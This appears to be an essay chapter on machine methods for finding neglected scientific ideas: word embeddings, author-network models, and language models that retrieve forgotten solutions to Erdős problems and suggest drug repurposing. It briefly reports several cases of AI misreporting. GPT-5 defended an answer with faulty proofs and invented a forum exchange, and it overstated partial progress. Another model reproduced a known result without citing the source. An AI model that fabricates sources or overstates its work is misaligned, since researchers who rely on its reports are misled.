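A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained a small neural network on 3.3 million abstracts to predict the words near a given word. The network's weights supplied a vector of 200 numbers for each of about 500,000 words. Although nobody explicitly taught the network any chemistry, the five formulas with vectors most similar to that of a well-known battery material all belonged to other battery materials of the same type.

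The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The team ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some compounds ranked high even though no abstract mentioned them together with that word or a related one, and the team treated these as predictions. One of them, CsAgGa₂Se₄, ranked high because it was associated with terms such as "band gap" and "chalcogenide", which are also associated with thermoelectrics.

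These terms serve the same role as Swanson's B. The mathematics is similar too. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* explains that the training method approximately compresses a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. Each value in the table is the logarithm of the quantity Wren used. An embedding can combine many weak links at once, but it is built from much the same data about which words occur together.

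The team first checked its predictions against physical calculations of the power factor, a component of thermoelectric performance. The ten highest-ranked compounds with available data averaged 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

The team then ran a time-sliced test, training 18 separate models, each on abstracts from before a different year between 2001 and 2018, and taking the top 50 predictions from each. Within five years, the predicted materials were on average eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics. They were only three times as likely as random materials with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. This second comparison is fairer, since no chemist would choose completely at random.

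The model's top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and which is now one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two of the others eight or nine years later than the model would have. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. Anubhav Jain, who led the project, told Berkeley Lab that some materials "could have conceivably been discovered years in advance". That seems fair for CuGaTe₂, though somebody would still have had to pick it out of the list and make it.

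Other groups have since built similar systems for materials science, but as of October 2025, Elicit had found few or no discoveries that began as predictions about the future. A better example comes from medicine, where in early 2020 BenevolentAI used machine learning and a database of connections drawn from the literature to look for a COVID-19 treatment. In two days it narrowed 378 drugs to six and chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Patients who received it in a trial recovered faster and were less likely to die, and American regulators authorised its emergency use that November. Newer systems increasingly use language models, which can follow an argument through an article instead of counting how often words occur together.

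### Predicting what scientists will study

A material may go unstudied because nobody who cares about the relevant property has come across it. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, modelled which researchers are likely to come across which materials. Their model records only which authors, materials and properties occur in each paper. A program takes random walks through these records. It might go from a property to a paper that mentions it, then to one of the paper's authors, then to another paper by that author and a material in it. If people who study a property have often worked with a certain material, or have co-authors who have, many walks will connect the property to the material. The program learns an embedding from these walks by treating them as sentences.

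With data from before 2001, this method was about twice as precise as Tshitoyan's at predicting the energy materials that researchers would later report. For COVID-19, 38% of the drugs it picked entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-based method. It could also predict who would make a discovery. On average, 40% of the 50 scientists it ranked highest for thermoelectric and ferroelectric materials published one in the following year.

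A version that ignored authors also beat the text-based method, so information about authors does not explain all of the improvement. The rest may come from leaving out vague words that only add noise. The COVID-19 figures count drugs that doctors chose to try, whether or not they worked.

Sourati and Evans then adapted the model to look for what scientists would miss. They combined a plausibility score from a word embedding with the distance in the network between a material and the people who study the property. A parameter, β, controls how the two are combined. Negative values favour materials close to those people, zero ignores distance, and positive values favour materials far from them. As β rose, scientists published fewer of the predicted discoveries, and for most properties those they did publish took longer to appear.

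### Research directions that nobody is placed to propose

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to whole research ideas. It searches for coherent ideas that are "cognitively unavailable", meaning that no existing group of researchers has the right background to think of them. An AI system broke 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and a clustering program grouped similar statements into 273 recurring "idea atoms". A typical paper combines about three.

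One model learned which atoms tend to occur in the same paper, which gives a coherence score. A second learned which atoms tend to occur in the same person's work. To score the availability of a combination, it finds the authors whose work fits best and takes the median of their scores, so that one unusually versatile author can't make an idea count as available. The ranking formula is

$$F_\beta=(1-\beta)\,z_C+\beta\,z_U$$

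where z_C is coherence and z_U is unavailability, both in standard deviations from the average. With β = 0.7, the value the team chose, a combination one standard deviation above average in coherence and two in unavailability scores 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7. The program scored all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms, and a language model wrote up the top 300 as research proposals.

For a time-sliced test, the team rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1.14 million combinations. Papers from 2025 contained 2,424 of these. The 10,000 most coherent combinations included 762 of them, 36 times as many as expected by chance. But only 29 of the 762 were new, because the atoms in the others had already occurred together in an earlier paper. Giving unavailability some weight (β = 0.4) raised the number of new ones to 40, about three times the chance level. This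 threefold improvement is more relevant than the 36-fold one, but the program still missed 1,371 of the year's 1,411 new combinations. At β = 0.9, it found none of the 2025 combinations.

These methods are better suited to finding missing connections between familiar things than to reviving a single neglected paper. They can represent an idea only if it recurs across papers, so they would probably miss one that appeared once in 1974. Tshitoyan's team compared its predictions with calculations only for compounds that occurred more than three times in the abstracts. Sourati and Evans found that their drug predictions were much more precise for diseases whose drugs the literature mentions often. Swanson's late experiment, which looked for subjects with only a few articles, is closer to a search for dormant ideas.

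### The blind spot of the time-sliced test

A time-sliced test checks predictions against later papers, so it measures well whether a method can predict what scientists will do anyway. But a machine that revives dormant ideas is most useful where scientists would otherwise have missed something, and the test counts those predictions as wrong. A program that picked out Mendel's paper in 1880 would have looked mistaken for the next twenty years. Sourati and Evans's results show this problem, since their model improved its score partly by learning where scientists' attention would go.

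Tests of newer systems have the same difficulty. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, had a language model read up to 100 papers on a question and propose general laws, then looked for evidence in papers from the following six months. When they asked for accurate laws, later papers had tested at least one prediction of 51% of them, and on average 90% of the evidence was favourable. When they asked for novel laws, 61% of the evidence was favourable, but later papers had tested only 16% of the laws, so the accuracy of the rest is unknown.

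A low score is therefore ambiguous, since ideas that nobody has taken up score zero whether they are good or bad. Waiting longer helps somewhat. Researchers could train a method on papers from before 1980 and check its predictions against everything published since, which would credit the method for ideas that took decades to catch on. Ideas that nobody has found yet would still count as failures. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their one-year test is only an early indication.

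Sourati and Evans offer a better reply by judging the unstudied candidates by scientific theory. For about 45% of the properties they examined, they could calculate how promising a material was whether or not anyone had studied it. For thermoelectrics they used computed power factors, and for diseases the distance between a drug's targets and the disease in a network of interacting proteins. As β rose above zero, the chance that scientists would publish a prediction fell steeply, but the average computed score held up until β reached about 0.4. In some cases, the candidates that scientists were likely to miss scored higher than the discoveries they published.

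This is the best evidence so far that scientists leave good candidates unexamined, but the calculations are an imperfect substitute for measurements. In Tshitoyan's study, computed power factors had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with measured ones (1 would be perfect agreement). A program that searches the literature is also less useful when researchers can easily use theory to score every candidate.

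Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave Artiles and colleagues' ideas an average score of 4.03, the same as ideas chosen by the language model Claude, while random combinations got 3.75. The gap is small, perhaps because Claude wrote up all the proposals and can make almost any combination sound reasonable. The random ideas did clearly worse after an automated system ran experiments on them and an AI judge compared the reports, but that comparison covered only ten ideas per method. Judges may also share the assumptions that led their field to overlook an idea.

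Experiments avoid most of these problems but cost far more. A convincing study would take candidates that a program ranked high and that no scientist was pursuing, mix them with randomly chosen ones, and have a laboratory test them all without knowing which were which. The trials of fish oil and baricitinib each tested a single suggestion, so they don't show how many others would have failed.

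## What language models have found in the old literature

The clearest evidence that language models can retrieve forgotten results comes from mathematics, where a specialist can check an old proof without a laboratory. Much of it concerns the work of Paul Erdős, who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of unsolved problems in them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems on a website, where he labels each one open or solved.

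### Ten answers and a retraction

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that problem 339 on Bloom's site looked too easy to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a solution published about 20 years earlier. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then had GPT-5 look for answers to every problem marked open. In all, it found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others.

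Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and some of his colleagues made similar claims. This sounded as if the model had proved ten new theorems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site listed a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

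The ten finds were still real retrievals. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) describe giving GPT-5 a link to a problem or a screenshot of it, and telling it to search the internet for a solution despite the label. Sawhney and Sellke checked the references it returned and saw no invented ones, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

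Problem 339 shows why people had missed some of these solutions. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it among many other problems in a 100-page paper in 1980, which about 700 later works cite. Anyone following the citations would have had to work out which of those works dealt with Problem 339. GPT-5 found the answer on its first attempt.

### Searching by concept

Problem 515 shows how a search by concept can get past unfamiliar wording. It concerns entire functions, which are functions such as polynomials or e^z that have a derivative everywhere in the complex plane. Erdős asked whether every entire function f that is not a polynomial has a path γ, running off to infinity, such that

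$$\int_\gamma |f(z)|^{-\lambda}\,|dz|<\infty\quad\text{for every }\lambda>0.$$

The function f must grow fast enough along the path to keep the integral finite. For f(z) = e^z, the positive real axis works, because the integral of e^{−λx} from zero to infinity is 1/λ.

A paper from 1984 proves a more general result without mentioning Erdős or his problem. It deals with subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of any circle is no greater than their average around the circle, and with integrals of e^{−F} for such a function F. If f is entire, then log |f| is subharmonic, and so is any positive multiple of it. Taking F = λ log |f| gives

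$$e^{-F(z)}=e^{-\lambda\log|f(z)|}=|f(z)|^{-\lambda},$$

which is exactly what Erdős wanted to integrate. One detail needed care. Wherever f is zero, log |f| is minus infinity, so the result applies only if the paper's definition of subharmonic allows this. GPT-5 helped the two mathematicians find the passages showing that it does.

GPT-5 settled a weaker form of Erdős problem 750 by adding a missing step to a result from a 1982 paper. The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. In the weaker form, the goal is to find a graph that needs infinitely many colours if joined points must differ in colour, yet in which any m points include almost m/2 with no lines among them. The 1982 paper constructs graphs in which any m points include (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with lines only between the groups. GPT-5 noticed, without being told to look for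 it, that the larger group is the set Erdős asked for, because it contains at least half of those points and has no lines inside it.

Christian Pommerenke solved Problem 1043 in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the reviewer for the main mathematical abstracting service overlooked it. Most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Swanson's Arrowsmith program compared only titles, so it could not have found a remark like this.

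### A connection that led to a new theorem

Nikita Zhivotovskiy of Berkeley used GPT-5 for a vaguer purpose. He and four colleagues had proved a theorem, and he wanted to know which other fields had something similar. The theorem concerns a set K of points with d non-negative coordinates. K must be compact (closed and bounded) and convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. The theorem guarantees a shortlist of at most 2^{8d} points of K such that every θ in K has some φ on the shortlist with

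$$\theta_j\le 32\,\varphi_j\qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,d.$$

The team needed this for density estimation, inferring a probability distribution from data. Suppose the distribution is a mixture of d known distributions in unknown proportions θ. There are infinitely many possible mixtures, but the theorem reduces them to a finite shortlist. Whatever the true mixture is, at least one mixture on the shortlist gives every outcome at least 1/32 of its true probability.

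GPT-5 replied that computer scientists study nearly the same thing under the name of approximate Pareto sets. For an engineer who wants a car to be fast, cheap and safe, an approximate Pareto set is a shortlist of designs that includes, for any possible design, one almost as good in every respect. In 2000 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed how short the list can be. If all scores lie between 1/R and R, and "almost as good" means within a factor of 1 + ε, its length for d criteria is on the order of (log R/ε)^{d−1}. Zhivotovskiy writes that their theorem looks unrelated to his at first sight, so a reader could take the reference for a hallucination.

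The connection led his team to extend their theorem to factors close to 1. For convex sets, the shortlist's length is now on the order of (log(1/ε)/ε)^{d−1}, regardless of R. For two objectives with ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000,000, the old expression gives about 138 and the new one about 23, ignoring constant factors.

Because the paper from 2000 was already well known in computer science, this was closer to the links between literatures that Swanson had looked for than to the revival of a dormant idea. Zhivotovskiy's theorem was not yet public, so the model could not have read about the link. But this is one success from a collection that OpenAI researchers helped to select. The same collection describes a failure, in which two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code. It defended its answer with a series of faulty proofs and invented a web forum exchange in which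 one of the scientists had asked the question and been given the same answer.

### How long the answers had gone unnoticed

Google DeepMind searched the list again in December 2025, running an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. The agent found published solutions to five of them (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The table gives the age, as of 2025, of each solution that can be dated.

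| Problem | Found by | Answer published | Years unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1043 | GPT-5 | 1961 | 64 |
| 333 | Aletheia | 1977 | 48 |
| 750 (partial) | GPT-5 | 1982 | 43 |
| 515 | GPT-5 | 1984 | 41 |
| 992 | Aletheia | 1994 | 31 |
| 705 | Aletheia | 2000 | 25 |
| 339 | GPT-5 | early 2000s | about 20 |
| 1105 (first half) | Aletheia | 2005 | 20 |
| 591 | Aletheia | 2010, announced by 1999 | 15 |

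Without the partial result, the median is 28 years. The GPT-5 cases may be older than usual because Sawhney and Sellke picked them to show how hard such searches can be.

Much less time was actually lost. Few people were looking for answers to most of these problems before Bloom listed them. The answer to problem 333 appeared in a paper by Erdős himself three years before the question was published. A 2018 survey had already pointed out the connection for problem 515, on page 27 of 256. The main loss was wasted effort. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 before discovering that someone had solved it in 1976, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

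### What the searches missed

GPT-5 had searched for solutions to every open problem on the site, yet Aletheia found five more published solutions within about two months. Bubeck and colleagues call a failed search a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print, but Aletheia's results suggest that it is quite weak evidence. This matters because Bloom and others, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had begun to post failed AI searches on the site.

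Aletheia also tried to solve the problems itself and returned 212 answers that it rated as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200. Of these, 137 were wrong, and 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question. The remaining 13 were the five retrievals, four solutions that Aletheia worked out but people then found in the literature, and four that seemed to be new. Two of those last four solved only part of a problem.

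Feng and colleagues once had nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier versions. They considered this literature search harder than checking the proofs. They think it plausible that people had also found the remaining solutions but had not thought them worth publishing. They conclude that the problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

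Problem 333 caused a second public embarrassment. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning that a language model had solved it on its own. Within hours another user pointed to the 1977 paper. DeepMind's team knew of that paper because Aletheia had retrieved it, so one AI system's search revealed that another had re-derived a known solution.

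### Tallies and what they leave out

Tao keeps a public table of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In February 2026, according to Scientific American, it showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved column since October. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases a model had pieced together existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two it had produced an original proof with little human input. The number of proofs counted as original depends on who is judging. At about the same time, Feng and colleagues listed ten results as new and autonomous, including two partial ones, but added that many were derivative on closer inspection and that three of them appeared to be inspired by earlier work of Carl Pomerance.

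This early split probably favoured retrieval because retrieval was easier. Published solutions to the listed problems are also limited in number, so retrieval's share was bound to fall as models became better at producing their own proofs.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom list five weaknesses in the public evidence. The first four come from Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. It is also unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, a problem known as contamination. The fifth weakness, their own addition, is that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

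OpenAI's announcements illustrate the first weakness. In August 2026 the company published ten new results and said each cost less than $2,000. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI did give a total for its much larger release in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

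Contamination is hard to rule out, even for people who try. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept to themselves. One contributor, Martin Hairer, had forgotten that an archived copy of his website contained a partial proof.

Contamination does little harm when the goal is to revive old ideas, because a model that reproduces a forgotten proof from its training data still makes the proof available again. Undisclosed failures are a more serious problem, because nobody can tell how often a search succeeds without knowing how often it fails. The Erdős searches are useful because the number of problems searched is known. GPT-5 found published solutions to roughly 1.5% of the problems marked open, and Aletheia found them for another 0.7%.

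### Drugs and cells

In medicine, an AI system's suggestion is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Most suggestions that laboratories have tested concern drug repurposing, which means using an existing drug to treat a different disease.

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses and criticise each other's. When asked for drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it suggested KIRA6, an experimental compound, which slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Researchers at Stanford used the same system to look for treatments for liver scarring. It proposed three molecular targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, was already approved to treat cancer.

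In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported that its AI system Robin had proposed ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The rationale was that patients would benefit if certain cells at the back of the eye cleared debris faster, and ripasudil had this effect on such cells in a dish.

Years before consulting GPT-5 Pro, Derya Unutmaz's immunology laboratory found that a sugar-like molecule, 2-DG, increased the proportion of one inflammatory type of immune cell, but it did not know why. Given a figure of the results, GPT-5 Pro suggested that 2-DG was interfering with the attachment of sugars to proteins, as well as with the cells' energy supply, and proposed testing this by adding the sugar mannose. It also predicted that a brief dose of 2-DG would make CAR-T cells, which are immune cells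 engineered to attack cancer, better at killing cancer cells. The laboratory had already observed this effect but had not published it, so the prediction has experimental support. The proposed mechanism still needed testing when Unutmaz described the case in November 2025.

All these experiments used cells or tissue, so they are much weaker evidence than the patient trial of baricitinib. The ideas they tested combined known facts about drugs and diseases, rather than reviving a single neglected paper as Swanson did with Vosgerau's report on magnesium and migraine.

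### Working a result out again

Finding a result in print matters less if a model can work it out. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested this ability with a recent paper on gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how long the steps can be if none is to lower the function by more than the step before it. Its first version proved that steps up to 1/L meet this condition, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and its second version raised the limit to the best possible value, 1.75/L. Given only the first version, GPT-5 Pro proved 1.5/L in about 18 minutes, using a different argument from the second version's. An internal model that could reason for hours reached 1.75/L without seeing the paper.

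The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently found some that surprised him, and the model had no access to his paper. At first it wrongly answered that there were none. In a new session, he gave it the simpler equation for empty space and then repeated the question. This time it found the symmetries in 18 minutes.

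Nobody can be sure that a model did not absorb an older result in training. Aletheia solved problem 1089, and experts then found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper. That paper does not appear in the agent's log, but its sequel appears many times. Feng and colleagues think this is probably a case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without citing the source. People who use the result then never learn of the original paper, which may contain other useful material.

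Finding a published answer is usually cheaper than producing a new proof. Finding the answer to Problem 339 took one query. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the agent unambiguously settled only four of the numbered problems on Bloom's site. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in OpenAI's October release cost $100 to $1,000. Nobody knows in advance whether an answer is in print, so it makes sense to search first and try a proof if the search fails.

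Access to old papers may not help much with the proof itself. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics preprints, although in an earlier test on conjectures about number sequences, such a library had made no difference to accuracy. The models may have already known most of what was useful in it, or those conjectures may not have required much background. The library is also a poor test of forgotten work, since preprint collections contain very little from before the 1990s.

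### What remains for old papers to add

By the end of 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems directly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved in a few months by AI or with heavy use of it. One is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Adamczewski and Bloom had earlier tested five models on 68 difficult Erdős problems; the best scored 3% and the others zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page, OpenAI's October release solved many of the 68 at once.

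Many of these solutions put older ideas to new uses. Erdős's unit distance conjecture concerned how often the same distance can occur among a set of points, and its refutation in May used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides the AI results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results. One of the most important October results limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), however, writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 results. A result can reuse old techniques and still contain a new idea, since seeing that a technique works in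 an unexpected place is itself a new idea.

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his own work in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems he considers as far apart as problems can be. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, he describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a different kind of object from another field. The solutions use this trick and two of his papers that build on it. His papers are too recent to be dormant ideas, but a model could use an older idea in the same way. Nobody would have to search for neglected papers, because the model would draw on them whenever a problem required them.

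For well-defined mathematical problems, then, separate searches for forgotten solutions will probably matter less as models improve. But someone still has to pose the problems, and Bloom's list supplied both the questions and a simple way to recognise an answer. Dormant ideas often don't answer a question anyone has posed. In 1962, for example, biologists weren't asking any question that Shimomura's protein could help them answer.

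Observations also differ from proofs in that reasoning alone cannot recover them. A model could re-derive Pommerenke's theorem, but it could not work out what happened to Vosgerau's ten migraine patients in 1973. Somebody has to find the report or repeat the experiment. Retrieval should therefore be most valuable in the experimental sciences, but there is much less evidence so far that language models do it well there.

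AI systems are also producing results faster than people can absorb them. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers. Tao warns that proofs are going from scarce to abundant, and notes that Bloom's site already held dozens of AI-generated proofs by August, many of which no expert had offered to vouch for. AI-written papers often don't relate their results to earlier work, which makes them harder to find later. Some of these results may well become neglected ideas themselves.

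## Telling valuable neglected ideas from the rest

A search of the old literature can return thousands of neglected papers, most of which went uncited because they had little to offer. Choosing which few to test is harder than finding them, since a forgotten claim in medicine or chemistry may take months of laboratory work to check.

### A program that predicts sleeping beauties

Dey and colleagues tried to predict which computer science papers would become sleeping beauties. They took 2,300 papers from 1960 to 1980 that met their fairly lenient definition and 2,300 others from the same years. For each paper they computed 14 features, such as the number of authors, how often other papers had cited those authors, and how many papers the journal or conference had published. They then trained a standard learning algorithm to separate the two groups using these features. The most useful feature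 was how widely a paper's citations were spread across subfields, while the length of its reference list hardly mattered.

Using data up to 1980, the program flagged 1,046 of the 2,300 sleeping beauties (a recall of 45%) and 380 of the other papers (a false-alarm rate of about 17%). Of all the papers it flagged, 73% were sleeping beauties, a measure called precision. With data up to 1995, recall rose to 65% and precision to 80%.

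The team describes the 1980 result as a prediction made immediately after publication, but by 1980 the oldest papers had been out for 20 years, and some may already have started to gain recognition. Because the study left out rarely cited papers, the program learned only to tell late successes from early ones and never had to rule out papers that would stay neglected.

### The effect of a low base rate

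In this test, half of the papers were sleeping beauties. In a real search, hardly any would be, and precision depends heavily on that proportion. If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the base rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the program screens 10,000 computer science papers like those in the study, of which 2.85% are sleeping beauties. It catches about 130 of the 285 sleeping beauties but also flags about 1,605 of the 9,715 other papers, so only about 7% of the flagged papers are sleeping beauties. Among machine learning papers in general, 0.23% are sleeping beauties, and the share among flagged papers falls to about 0.6%. The last row of the table uses van Raan's finding that about 4 in 10,000 physics papers took off after ten years of neglect.

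| Papers screened (10,000 of each) | Base rate | Flagged | Sleeping beauties among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test's equal mixture | 50% | 3,100 | 2,274 | 73% |
| Computer science, at least 20 citations by 2011 | 2.85% | 1,735 | 130 | 7% |
| Machine learning, all papers | 0.23% | 1,659 | 10 | 0.6% |
| Physics, after ten years of neglect | 0.04% | 1,653 | 2 | 0.1% |

These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on recall and the false-alarm rate staying the same for papers quite unlike those in the test, and because van Raan defined late success differently from Dey's team. A newer program would probably do better. But when only a few papers in a thousand are worth finding, most of the papers flagged by any filter with a false-alarm rate of several percent will be false alarms.

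A list of candidates is worth checking if its precision exceeds the cost of checking one candidate divided by the value of a success. Suppose a revived result is worth $1 million on average and a laboratory test costs $20,000. The threshold is then 2%, so a list with 7% precision is worth testing and one with 0.6% is not. If a $10 calculation could replace the laboratory test, even the worst list in the table would be worth checking. Cheaper tests, including automated experiments, could therefore help as much as better judgment about which candidates to test.

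However, a check that takes little effort but often errs is just another weak filter, and combining weak filters helps little. Each filter like Dey's multiplies the odds that a flagged paper is a sleeping beauty by r/f, or about 2.75. With a base rate of 0.23%, six such filters would be needed to reach about 50% precision, even if their errors were independent. Fewer than 1% of the sleeping beauties would pass all six.

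Miura and colleagues found that the rarity of a citation (roughly, how unusual it is for work in one area to cite work in the other) does not predict which citation will wake a sleeping beauty. They concluded that there is no easy way to detect such papers early or to limit the areas in which to look for them.

### Predicting which idea will work

Unlike Dey's program, language models can at least read a paper's argument. The best evidence that they can judge ideas comes from AI research, where researchers can use benchmark scores to tell fairly objectively which of two methods worked better.

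Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two methods and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method had appeared after the model's training data ended. Without further training, leading models did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time after the team trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers.

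The team also compared the model with researchers on 45 pairs about language processing. The model got 64.4% of them right, and the majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%. Combining the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, gave 60%. The model's lead over the majority vote is only seven pairs, which is suggestive but weak evidence. The model's accuracy was similar, at 63.6%, on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a related project.

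A much smaller model can learn the same task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on most of them. It chose correctly in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method performed best at the time. The team reports that the ability carried over to 705 separate pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later.

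These results are impressive for a task that specialists find so hard, but they don't show that a model could find valuable ideas in old literature. Both methods in a pair were usually good enough to be published and benchmarked, and picking the better of two respectable ideas is much easier than finding one good idea among a thousand bad ones. Recent knowledge also seems to matter, since the same training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, whose data ended in 2021, only from 45% to 53.7%. A model may have little information about the research around an idea that nobody has followed up since 1974.

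### How ideas fare once somebody tries them

People are also poor judges of untested ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each about how to prompt language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

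| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers had rated the AI ideas clearly higher as proposals, but those ratings fell far more once the ideas were carried out and ended up slightly lower. With 43 projects, that final difference is not statistically significant. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, and they could not foresee problems such as high computing costs or no gain over a simpler method.

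The correlations matter more than the averages for anyone choosing which neglected ideas to test. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, so the first scores barely predicted which projects would turn out well. With about 20 projects in each group, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. The ideas were also all of one type, and AI systems have improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, if experts' ratings predict the results of three-month projects in their own field this poorly, we shouldn't expect much from ratings of ideas in distant fields.

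A published idea has one advantage over a new proposal because somebody may already have tried it. Vosgerau's migraine paper reported results from ten patients, so a reader could weigh that evidence instead of guessing. The advantage disappears when the old paper only proposes an idea, or when it reports a failure that new technology might reverse.

Experts do not fully agree even on whether an idea is new. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), two experts judged the novelty of 51 ideas against the most relevant papers. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.68 in a second round, with simpler categories and a fixed set of papers to consult. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one expert had overlooked something in a paper. Language models may add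 another bias, since according to earlier work cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), the reviews they write focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

### Forecasting what science will do next

Other studies test whether models can predict the course of research. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent literature on a machine learning topic and asked for five ideas. A second model then checked whether papers from the next few months matched any of them. Across 624 such trials, at least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched a later paper 49% of the time when the model worked from recent abstracts, and 76% of the time when it first condensed the literature into a paragraph.

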